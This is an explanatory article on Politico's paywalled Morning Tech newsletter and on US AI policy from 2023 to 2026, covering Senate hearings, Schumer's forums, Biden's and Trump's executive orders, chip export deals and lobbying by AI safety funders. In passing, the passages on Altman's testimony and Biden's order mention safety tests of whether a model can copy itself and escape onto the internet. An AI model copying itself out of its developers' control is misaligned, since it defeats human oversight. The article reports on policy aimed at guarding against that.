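# Politico's Morning Tech newsletter and the politics of AI in Washington, 2023 to 2025

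## What Morning Tech is, who writes it and how much of it can be read

Morning Tech (abbreviated to MT in its own pages) is a weekday newsletter on US technology policy from Politico, a Washington news company that began in 2007 and covers government and lobbying. It goes out at about 6 a.m., and since April 2022 it has gone only to subscribers of Politico Pro, the company's paid service for people who work on policy. It reports on Congress, the White House, the regulatory agencies, the courts and lobbyists, and its subjects include broadband subsidies, antitrust and children's safety online. Only three complete issues from 2023 to 2025 are open to the public, and the lead story in all three was about artificial intelligence.

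Morning Tech's format comes from Playbook, Politico's general politics newsletter. Owens's *How Politico kicked off the editorial newsletter renaissance* traces Playbook to a chatty 2007 memo that co-founder Mike Allen wrote for his bosses and then began sending to campaign officials, reporters and White House staff. Subscribers could read all of Playbook in their inboxes, it had a recognizable author, and companies paid to place messages in it, at $15,000 a week by 2010. Morning Tech applies the same format to a single policy area.

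### Readers, price and the end of the free edition

A University of North Carolina podcast page describes the newsletter's audience as people who work in tech policy. Fortune reported in 2021 that lobbyists and political staffers bought Politico's high-end subscriptions, and called that business the company's biggest earner. Politico Pro brought in over $100 million in 2023, more than half of Politico's revenue, according to a Vanity Fair figure that The Public's Radio repeated in an NPR report.

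Politico does not disclose what a Pro subscription costs. In *Trump, Online Posts Misrepresent Government Subscriptions to News Services*, FactCheck.org calculated some prices from federal contract records. The Federal Trade Commission paid $45,378 in October 2024 to renew 14 annual subscriptions, about $3,200 each, and the Department of Health and Human Services paid about $2,900 each for 49. In *CEO of Politico's parent company to Trump*, Reilly reported for CNN that Mathias Döpfner, who runs Politico's German owner, Axel Springer, had put the number of Pro subscribers at about 5,000, some 6% of them in government. These figures are consistent only if "subscriber" usually means an organization with several seats, because 5,000 people paying $3,000 each would bring in $15 million, far less than $100 million. So probably well over 5,000 people can open a Pro newsletter. It is unknown how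 many of them open Morning Tech, one of many newsletters that Pro sends.

Anyone could get a free version of Morning Tech until spring 2022. Politico's *House to unpack Big Tech's effect on journalism* (2021) opens with an editor's note identifying it as the free version of a newsletter that reached Pro subscribers at 6 a.m. Politico had earlier planned to cut the free editions of several Pro newsletters to once a week, and later the technology one too, according to MediaPost's *'Politico' Takes Daily Newsletters Weekly For Some Readers*. The free Morning Tech either never went weekly or later returned to daily, because the issue of 30 March 2022 carried the line "Delivered daily by 10 a.m."

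In the same issue, *South Carolina faces suit over data-scraping ban* (Bordelon, 2022), Politico announced that only Pro subscribers would receive Morning Tech from 1 April, and that it would launch Digital Future Daily, a newsletter for a broader readership, on 4 April. The day after the launch, an advertisement in the Playbook issue *Why Biden's base is in distress* (Lizza and Daniels, 2022) described Digital Future Daily as "our morning technology newsletter, re-imagined", although it came out in the afternoon. There is no sign that Politico brought back the free edition of Morning Tech. Anyone who read Morning Tech from 2023 to 2025 had a paid subscription, usually through an employer, or had it forwarded to them.

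### How an issue is built

The writer opens with a greeting and something personal. On 6 February 2024 Mallory Culhane wrote about watching *The Bachelor* with a roommate (Culhane (2024), in *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation*), and a day later about a new novel by Kristin Hannah (Culhane (2024), in *The race to regulate deepfakes, AI before November*). A request for tips follows, and then the newsletter's sections, most of which recur. The third complete issue is from 20 November 2025 (Miller (2025), in *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil*).

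| Department | What goes in it | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Driving the Day | A short teaser for the lead story | All three |
| Tech of the Town | The lead story at length | All three |
| At the White House | Moves by the president and staff | 6 Feb 2024, 20 Nov 2025 |
| On the Hill | Bills, letters and votes in Congress | All three |
| On K Street | Lobbying by companies and trade groups | Both 2024 issues |
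| In the Courts | Rulings and lawsuits | 6 Feb 2024 |
| Antitrust | Competition policy | 7 Feb 2024 |
| On Today's Pod | A plug for Politico's technology podcast | 20 Nov 2025 |
| Quick Downloads | One- or two-sentence items, many linking to other outlets | All three |
| Transitions | Who has changed jobs | All three |
| Events calendar | Hearings, panels and webinars, with times | All three |

Morning Tech splits longer items into short paragraphs introduced by tags such as "The backdrop" or "Easier said than done", so that readers can skim. In the 2024 issues, senators' names link to Pro's directory of Congress, bills to its legislation tracker and events to its calendar, so the newsletter also leads readers to the data tools that come with the subscription. The web version lists two account managers below the author's details.

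### Exclusives and sponsors

Morning Tech uses the label "First in MT" for a document it has received before general release. For example, the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, wrote to the White House about competition rules for federal chip subsidies and gave Morning Tech a copy before making the letter public. Culhane ran an item on it in the issue of 7 February 2024, the morning the letter went out. The item summarized the demands, quoted a sentence and noted that the group had shared the letter exclusively with MT. Officials and congressional aides could find the group's case in their inboxes before the working day began, and the newsletter got an item its rivals did not have, with little work.

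Morning Tech gives the label to nearly any kind of document. In the March 2022 issue Bordelon used it for a lawsuit that civil rights groups would file that morning, a survey of small businesses and a House bill due for introduction the same day. Senators also give the newsletter exclusives. The 7 February issue carried a letter from two senators to the Federal Communications Commission, "shared exclusively with MT", though without the label. On 20 November 2025 Miller gave the label to a letter that more than 250 groups had sent to congressional leaders the day before. Playbook has a similar label, "First in Playbook", and Axios (2023) headed a survey item "Exclusive" after the researchers had shared their findings with its reporter.

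The label indicates only the timing of an item. Whether the item includes the other side depends on the writer and the day. Bordelon presented the small-business survey, which showed support for tougher antitrust law, alongside a conservative group's poll with contrary results. The labeled items of February 2024 and November 2025 quote the letters but include no reply from anyone who disagreed.

Interest groups can also pay for space. The 20 November 2025 issue was "presented by" Don't Break What Works, a project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. In a short message near the top and a longer one at the end, the sponsor asked Congress to reject the App Store Freedom Act. It warned that the bill would bring in malware and fraud by forcing app stores to accept unvetted apps and risky payment systems. The editorial items did not mention the bill,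 so readers got only the sponsor's account of it.

The March 2022 issue offers some evidence against the suspicion that sponsors steer the coverage, though it is only one issue and dates from when the newsletter was free. Its sponsor, an app developers' trade group, used its messages to oppose two antitrust bills, while Bordelon's survey item in the same issue presented the views of supporters of one of them. Sponsorship continued after the free edition ended. Politico's chief executive Goli Sheikholeslami and editor-in-chief John Harris wrote that advertising and sponsorships support its free journalism and that Pro is "different" (Sheikholeslami and Harris (2025), in *A note to our readers*), but the November 2025 issue drew on both sponsorship and Pro subscriptions.

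### Writers, sister products and rivals

One reporter usually anchors the newsletter, and colleagues contribute items. Alexandra Levine left *The New York Times* to take over from Cristiano Lima in March 2019, according to the staff memo in *Politico hires Levine to write the Morning Tech newsletter* (Roush, 2019). Brendan Bordelon, previously at *National Journal*, followed on 25 January 2022 (Ahmed, 2022, *Bordelon to join Politico to anchor "Morning Tech" newsletter*). He then moved to a new beat on the technology industry's influence, according to a memo published by Talking Biz News, where he later investigated AI lobbying. By 10 February 2023, Culhane, who had joined Politico as a digital producer, was the main writer (Roush, 2023, *Culhane becomes Politico's Morning Tech writer*).

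Culhane was still writing Morning Tech in February 2024, but it is unclear who had the job between then and autumn 2025. In late October 2025 Politico chose Katherine Long, an assistant editor, as anchor, according to Roush (2025), in *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*. But Gabby Miller had the byline on 20 November, and Long was on the list of contacts at the end, so the two may have been sharing the job. That list had eight names, down from twelve in February 2024. Steve Heuser, the global technology editor, came first on both lists. He left in a restructuring in March 2026, according to Roush (2026), in *Politico global tech editor Heuser among the departures*.

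Politico served wider audiences with its other technology products, Digital Future Daily, which Heuser designed, and POLITICO Tech, a podcast hosted by Steven Overly. The company has since begun using the name "Decoded by POLITICO" for technology newsletters, including one on technology law that Roush (2026) described on 1 December 2026 in *Politico is launching a tech legal newsletter*. It is unclear whether Morning Tech continues under its old name.

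Competitors sell similar coverage to similar readers. Axios has a technology policy newsletter in its Pro line, and Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, offers a premium technology service with scoops and lobbying news. *The Washington Post* had a newsletter called The Technology 202 (2022). In February 2026 its newer venture, Washington Post Intelligence, hired Politico reporter Benjamin Guggenheim to write about AI and technology policy (Roush, 2026, *Washington Post Intelligence hires Guggenheim to write AI/tech policy newsletter*). Guggenheim had contributed to Morning Tech's 20 November issue.

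### The subscription dispute of February 2025

Some of the agencies that Pro covers also subscribe to it, which became a political problem in early 2025. On Tuesday 4 February a technical fault delayed Politico's payroll. Supporters of President Trump on X linked the delay to the administration's freeze on the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and shared screenshots from the federal spending database as proof that USAID had been funding Politico. The next day the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that more than $8 million in what she called subsidized subscriptions would stop. On Thursday Trump called such payments a "payoff" for good stories about Democrats. Axios reported that the White House had told the General Services Administration, which handles federal contracting, to cancel every media contract it paid for.

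The $8 million was the total that all federal agencies spent on Politico subscriptions in fiscal year 2024. USAID spent $44,000 over two years on E&E News, Politico's energy and environment service. FactCheck.org also counted $10.2 million in federal commitments to Politico in fiscal years 2017 to 2020, mostly under Trump, and $22.8 million in the next four years, mostly under Biden. *News outlet Politico got dragged into the USAID chaos* (Dyos, 2025) reports a higher figure from a Politico executive, more than $16 million, but doesn't state the period it covers, and nobody has reconciled it with the database. The article also cites a *Washington Post* finding that 38 House Republicans spent over $300,000 on Politico subscriptions in the first nine months of 2024.

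Politico answered that it had never taken a subsidy or a grant. "This is not funding. It is a transaction," Sheikholeslami and Harris wrote, adding that most Pro subscribers work in the private sector and that 90% renew each year. Döpfner conceded that the government was free to stop buying subscriptions. Health and Human Services, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs canceled theirs within days, and the State Department, in a memo, prioritized ending contracts with Politico and five other news organizations, according to Poynter's *News Suppression* (2025).

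The cuts seem to have done little damage. *Axel Springer's CEO — and biggest star — is chasing his next deal* (Tani, 2025) cites two people familiar with Politico's finances who said the cuts made no "meaningful dent" in revenue. In 2026 the media newsletter Status described executives as focused on regaining lost subscription revenue, but it did not link the losses to the government.

### Which issues survive

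Because of the paywall, an issue from these years becomes public only when someone with a copy posts it, and those with a reason to post it are usually mentioned in it. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, hosts the two issues from February 2024 on his website. One reports his proposals on AI, and the other reports a letter he co-signed. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, hosts the November 2025 issue, where it is the first signatory named in the "First in MT" item. Politico addressed that copy to a member of its own technology staff, so a colleague at Politico may well have passed it along.

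Shorter extracts survive the same way. The trade group NetChoice reposted a passage from Politico's *Key Hill staffers to know on tech* that quotes NetChoice's president, and the American Economic Liberties Project keeps part of a 2022 issue on its site. The free issue of March 2022 is an exception because nobody picked it for its contents. It is on a blog that seems to republish every email it receives, including Facebook notifications.

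Three issues are a small sample, and they were not chosen at random. Two come from consecutive days, none is from 2023, and 21 months separate the second from the third. The people and groups covered in the issues chose them, so the letters and policy proposals that senators and advocacy groups like to circulate probably take up more space in them than in an ordinary week's issues. Measuring how often Morning Tech quoted industry compared with industry's critics, or how its attention to AI rose and fell, would require Politico's subscriber archive.

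## Federal AI policy from the 2023 hearings to Trump's reversal

Congress held many hearings and meetings on AI from 2023 to 2025 but passed no broad law on it, so federal policy came mainly from the White House. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on their most powerful AI models. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and that year he loosened controls on selling advanced chips abroad. Most of Politico's publicly available coverage of these events comes from its website, its podcast and Digital Future Daily.

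### Altman's licensing proposal

In early May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Politico's *‘It’s got everyone’s attention’* described a Congress with many AI proposals but no agreement on their purpose. The split did not follow party lines. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted a commission to study how, or even whether, Congress should regulate AI. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, thought Congress already knew enough to act, and worried that AI could tell somebody how to build a bioweapon. Software companies wanted some federal rules, partly to reassure their customers and partly because they feared the European Union, China or the states would set the rules first. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favored mandatory rules but wouldn't suggest any.

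On 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked witnesses before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for specific reforms. Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He would also set safety standards, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and require audits by independent experts. Altman meant the licenses for future systems, not existing models. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set the threshold would be by the amount of computing that goes into a model, but that he preferred to define it by dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

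The other two witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, wanted one, along with a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued instead that the government should regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones, and that existing agencies could do much of the work.

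Morning Tech took up the same question on 18 May. That edition is not public, but *The one big problem Washington faces on AI* (Robertson, 2023) described it in that day's Digital Future Daily. Robertson wrote that Culhane "nodded to the general understanding in the tech industry" that AI rules would need expertise in each sector. She quoted Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who said the United States "should lean into the sector-specific approach" because regulators know their own industries. This was close to IBM's position and far from Altman's. Robertson also cited Tom Wheeler, a former telecommunications regulator who wanted a new agency for digital platforms, and Neil Chilson, a libertarian-leaning researcher who was puzzled about what problem such an agency would solve. It is unknown whether Culhane's item included a similar range of views.

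### Nine closed meetings

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He promised a series of AI Insight Forums, closed-door meetings where invited guests would brief senators. He hosted nine between 13 September and 6 December with Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, put the number of guests at 165.

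The first forum drew the most criticism. About 60% of its 22 guests were public figures from well-known technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Miller later joined Politico and wrote the Morning Tech issue of 20 November 2025. More than 65 senators came but could not ask questions, and the press could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. Schumer reported that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether the government should regulate AI. They disagreed on how, as Altman and IBM had in May. Some wanted a new agency, and others preferred to use existing bodies.

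Later guest lists were broader, but the 21 guests at the last forum, on national security, included only two from civil liberties groups and one from a labor union. At the forum on "doomsday scenarios", Schumer gave each guest 30 seconds to state the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI.

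Mike Capps, who runs an AI company and attended the seventh forum, defended holding it in private. He told Lazzaro that the senators who came were there to learn, and that nobody was trying for a partisan moment on television. That is a reasonable argument for private briefings, but Warren's objection was about who got to brief the senators while they were deciding what to write into law.

Politico was skeptical from the start. *Senate Starts to Fracture Over How to Govern AI* (2023), published the day after the first forum, reported that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were already working on their own comprehensive AI rules. The two led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, and they had held a hearing on their proposals the day before Schumer's meeting. Other senators were drafting narrower bills on subjects such as how the government buys automated systems. Two weeks later, Senator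 Mark Warner argued on Politico's technology podcast that Congress should be less ambitious about AI. After the final forum, Schumer still spoke of "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation", while Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in.

### Biden's order of 30 October 2023

Biden signed an executive order on AI before the forums had finished. Semafor's *Biden to sign sweeping artificial intelligence order* described it as a government-wide push to regulate AI while bills languished in Congress. The order covered areas including safety, privacy, equity and jobs, and most of it was instructions to federal agencies.

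The main duty on companies was to report on their most powerful models. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring three kinds of information from any company developing such a model, or intending to:

- its training plans, and how it protects the training process from attack
- who owns and holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how the company secures them
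- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm, for example by helping with biological weapons, finding software flaws or copying itself

Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

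The order used a computing-power threshold, which Altman had called the easiest option, but it did not adopt his licensing plan. A company had to tell the government about a model above the threshold but did not need permission to build or release it.

The administration and Politico explained the order's length differently. A senior administration official compared AI policy to a decathlon and told reporters that "we don't have the luxury of picking" among the events. Politico, in an analysis quoted by Political Wire, called the order a "111-page laundry list" that had quickly won support from both the industry and its critics. It suggested that the White House was trying "to paper over the growing tension between Washington’s rival AI factions", some of them influential in the Democratic Party. Earlier that month, Politico had reported on one source of this tension, effective altruists'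 funding of AI fellows in congressional offices.

The two explanations are compatible, since an order that deals with bioweapons, discrimination and jobs covers many real problems and also gives every faction something to praise. Politico inferred its explanation from the order's scale, and no official confirms it in the quoted passage. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor, raised a practical doubt in the same analysis, noting that Washington had struggled to carry out earlier executive orders on AI, according to Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden’s vast new AI order*.

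Opponents first attacked the reporting requirement. Biden had imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government broad powers over private companies for national defense. In late January 2024, days before the first major deadlines, Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reported that technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were trying to undo it. One critic, Schumer's forum partner Rounds, told Politico that "there's not a national emergency" on AI.

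### Implementation in the issue of 6 February 2024

Morning Tech's issue of 6 February 2024, published about a week after those deadlines, shows how the newsletter covered the order once agencies had to carry it out. Culhane led with a 10 a.m. hearing at which two House Science subcommittees would discuss how federal agencies could support AI research. Much of the story was about the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics computing power, data and AI models they could not otherwise afford.

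Biden's order had told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot version, and the agency had launched a two-year pilot less than two weeks earlier. Congress would have to fund anything permanent, which a White House task force had estimated would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or roughly $430 million a year. Members of both parties backed a bill to fund it, the CREATE AI Act. Culhane noted that the bill would redirect money Congress had already authorized for AI in a 2021 defense act, which might matter to Republicans reluctant to spend more. Authorization only permits spending, however, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. Culhane pointed out that lawmakers were then negotiating the year's spending bills, so the hearing could influence them.

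Culhane had the prepared remarks of two of that morning's speakers. Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, planned to say that the cost of computing had widened the gap between Big Tech and everyone else. Louay Chamra, the engineering dean at Oakland University in Michigan, would ask for wider access to federal research programs, some of which excluded universities in Oakland's research category. This was useful to lobbyists and congressional aides, who could read at 5:45 a.m. what Collins would say four hours later and which funding argument was likely to work. Readers without a stake in the spending bills would have learned less from it.

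Shorter items covered people outside the hearing who wanted Congress to act. Senator Hickenlooper had proposed auditing standards for AI and a national privacy law. BSA, a software trade group, wanted Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, and its lobbyist Craig Albright said lawmakers had spent 2023 learning and should now legislate. The issue did not mention the reporting duty for powerful models or the campaign against it, though Morning Tech may have covered both on other days.

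### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

On 15 May 2024, Schumer's group published the result of the forums, a 31-page roadmap. It called for federal spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, according to Brookings' *What to make of the new AI Roadmap* (2024), and endorsed the CREATE AI Act. According to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024), the senators mostly asked committees to "consider" or "explore" legislation, on subjects such as transparency and companies' liability for harm. They supported a federal privacy law. They also asked committees to better define artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and to assess how likely and how dangerous it was.

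Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that technology companies widely welcomed the Senate roadmap's light touch. Most civil society groups did not, and *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected their reactions. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic" and warned that the $32 billion could strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure. Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" only three times in the document, twice in the appendix. Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's earlier blueprint for AI rights and been a guest at the second forum, objected that a year of closed-door work had produced a text without protections for fundamental rights.

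Schumer defended the roadmap as only a starting point. "We're not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan", he had said earlier in May, and committees would turn the recommendations into bills as each was ready. He called innovation his "North Star" but said AI would not reach its potential if it undermined civil rights or economic security. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he said Congress had made a bipartisan effort to enhance and regulate AI when it could have watched from the sidelines.

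Going committee by committee was a retreat from the comprehensive legislation of his December speech, and it depended on the committees moving quickly in an election year. Politico's *Chuck Schumer just fired the Senate’s AI starting gun* (2024), the notes to a podcast episode, predicted "a flurry of legislative action". Committees did take up bills, including some on election deepfakes, but Congress had passed neither a major AI law nor the CREATE AI Act when the session ended in January 2025. Politico's first reading, that the Senate was splitting, proved more accurate.

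Lieu co-led the House's own bipartisan task force, which released a report in December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force advised Congress to move step by step and to rely on regulators that already knew their sectors, much as Omaar had told Morning Tech 19 months earlier. By then Trump had won the presidential election, and Republicans were about to take over the Senate.

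### Trump's revocation and the action plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 in a batch titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty. Three days later, Trump asked his advisers for a plan to keep the United States ahead in AI. He did not at first repeal a second order, which Biden had signed a week before leaving office, although the Cato Institute noted that the order's clean energy requirement for new AI data centers clashed with Trump's dislike of wind power.

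The AI Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025, along with three executive orders that Trump signed at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race". One order sped up permits for data centers, one promoted exports of American AI, and one directed agencies to avoid buying models that the administration considered ideologically biased. Brookings (2025) judged that the policy mostly let AI firms set their own rules, but that its ideological demands would hold back development and threaten free speech.

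Some federal oversight returned in 2026, but it was voluntary. On 21 May Trump abandoned a planned order on AI after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, phoned to pass on the industry's fear that it would be too burdensome. Politico described three rival camps in the White House, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). In June Trump signed an order under which developers can give the government early access to their most advanced models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stressed that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of AI models, so it rules out the system Altman had asked for in 2023.

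### Chip controls and the Saudi deal

Export controls took longer to loosen. Biden first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. A year later, Politico's podcast described the loopholes in those rules, and within two weeks the administration expanded the rules to cover more of the chips that companies need to develop AI. The podcast then interviewed Thea Rozman Kendler, the Commerce Department official behind the expanded rules.

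In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its "diffusion rule" sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy nearly as many chips as they liked, China and other adversaries could buy almost none, and everyone else, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, faced caps. The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the largest AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objected that the rule would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. On 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Riyadh and two days before companies had to comply, his Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

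The results of that trip were the background to Morning Tech's lead story on 20 November 2025. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had just visited Washington, where he raised a pledge to invest $600 billion in the United States to $1 trillion and signed an agreement on AI. Late on 19 November the Commerce Department approved the sale of 70,000 Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. Half were for Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the crown prince, and half for G42, an Abu Dhabi company. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department's export control bureau would monitor.

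Miller reported both the industry's gains and the objections of national security experts. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that guarantees about how the data centers operate could ease some concerns. But she warned that such deals give "significant geopolitical leverage" to an authoritarian government with strong links to China, and argued that American companies short of energy at home should build in more trusted countries. Jon Alterman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, said the administration wanted the Saudis and Emiratis aligned with the United States on AI, not with China.

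The State Department gave Morning Tech a statement that played down the risks. It said the partnership would export "the full AI technology stack" to countries on the path to growth, "free speech, and freedom". Miller had already reminded readers that US intelligence believed the crown prince had ordered the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and that Trump had said "things happen" when asked about it. The part of the statement she quoted does not address Egan's point about China.

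Miller also questioned how much of the news was new. Humain had announced agreements with half a dozen technology companies that afternoon, including one with Musk's xAI for a 500-megawatt data center. Qualcomm, another of the companies, had announced a similar project during Trump's visit in May, and its spokesperson told Morning Tech that the latest version was "an evolution of the partnership".

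The story took up much of an issue that was otherwise mostly about White House plans to override state AI laws. Less than three weeks later, on 8 December, Trump relaxed the controls on China itself. He said Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

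## Politico's reporting on AI safety and accelerationist lobbying

Politico covered the money behind AI policy mainly in news stories by Brendan Bordelon, a former Morning Tech anchor who still contributed to the newsletter. In late 2023 he investigated the funding of AI safety advocates, who want rules to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In 2024 he turned to their opponents, including large technology companies and accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few new rules.

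### The October 2023 investigation

On 13 October 2023, a month after the first AI Insight Forum, Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many effective altruists believe advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

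Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had incubated, then took over the program. Horizon gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, after which fellows and offices choose each other, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Most fellows earn $105,000 a year. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, so a senator can get a technical expert without using the office's staff budget.

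Bordelon found Horizon fellows working for Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Schumer's three partners in the forums. Another fellow had gone directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for advanced AI. Horizon had also placed current or former fellows with the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Photographs showed the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices inside the September forum.

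The foundation's grants to think tanks were much larger. It had given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and in 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND, a policy research organization that often works for the government. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also sat on a trust that helps govern Anthropic. In April 2023 a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the plan was not final.

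Open Philanthropy had close ties to AI companies too. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. One of the foundation's officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

Bordelon documented all of this with grant records, emails, photographs and interviews. He relied mostly on critics for the larger charge that the network was pushing Congress toward imagined catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

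The article doesn't identify any clause that a fellow wrote, or any bill on present harms that an office dropped because of a fellow. Its main evidence that fellows helped write bills was a statement on Open Philanthropy's website that they would be involved in "drafting legislation". Stretton also treated a foundation with ties to two AI companies as if it were the industry, and the two companies disagreed on licensing. Altman had asked for licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said it "looks like picking winners".

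Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. Bordelon wrote that many experts disagreed. Both views can be right at different stages, since a rule that applies only above some level of capability does not burden a small company until it grows large enough to challenge the leaders.

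### The follow-ups of December 2023

Seven weeks later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed six AI fellows in the Senate, including in some of the same offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had suggested the program to the association's chief executive over dinner in July and asked friends at the companies to contribute. The companies said they had no role in choosing or placing the fellows.

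Heinrich and Rounds each had one of these fellows and one from Horizon, which had given the new program $150,000. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who hosted another fellow, said congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed". That shortage explains the fellowships more simply than a takeover by effective altruists does, because the offices lacked expertise and accepted it from whoever would pay for it.

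The next dispute was over research grants. On 14 December, six leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute under Biden's executive order. They complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential", according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), and asked how NIST would award its grants. Committee staff said NIST had told them in November that it planned to fund two outside groups without apparent competition.

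Politico's story of 26 December, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified one of the two groups as RAND. The letter named neither group, but a footnote criticized a RAND report for lacking academic peer review. Bordelon's sources for RAND's involvement were two unnamed people, a researcher and a policy specialist at a technology company. A committee spokesperson would not confirm it, and NIST said "no determinations have been made". The evidence for the lawmakers' complaint is therefore stronger than the evidence for the grant in the headline.

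Politico published *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a long account of the culture clash between effective altruists and the rest of Washington, on 30 December. Bordelon wrote that "a small army" of effective altruists was dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. He described a group house and a taste for polyamory, and quoted a biosecurity researcher who called the movement a cult. Several critics asked for anonymity because they feared losing grants from funders linked to the movement. Their fear is some evidence of the movement's influence, unlike the lifestyle details and the cult remark.

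Other parts of the same story suggest the movement was struggling. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Lieu was noncommittal and wondered why so few people asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, had heard that the movement was "having trouble getting through". Another researcher said that scary predictions impressed policymakers for a meeting or two, but the effect faded if nobody proposed something policymakers could do.

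### The replies and the question of secrecy

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon that the program did not pursue policy goals or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turned away donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Bordelon had found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" but also said that the program valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

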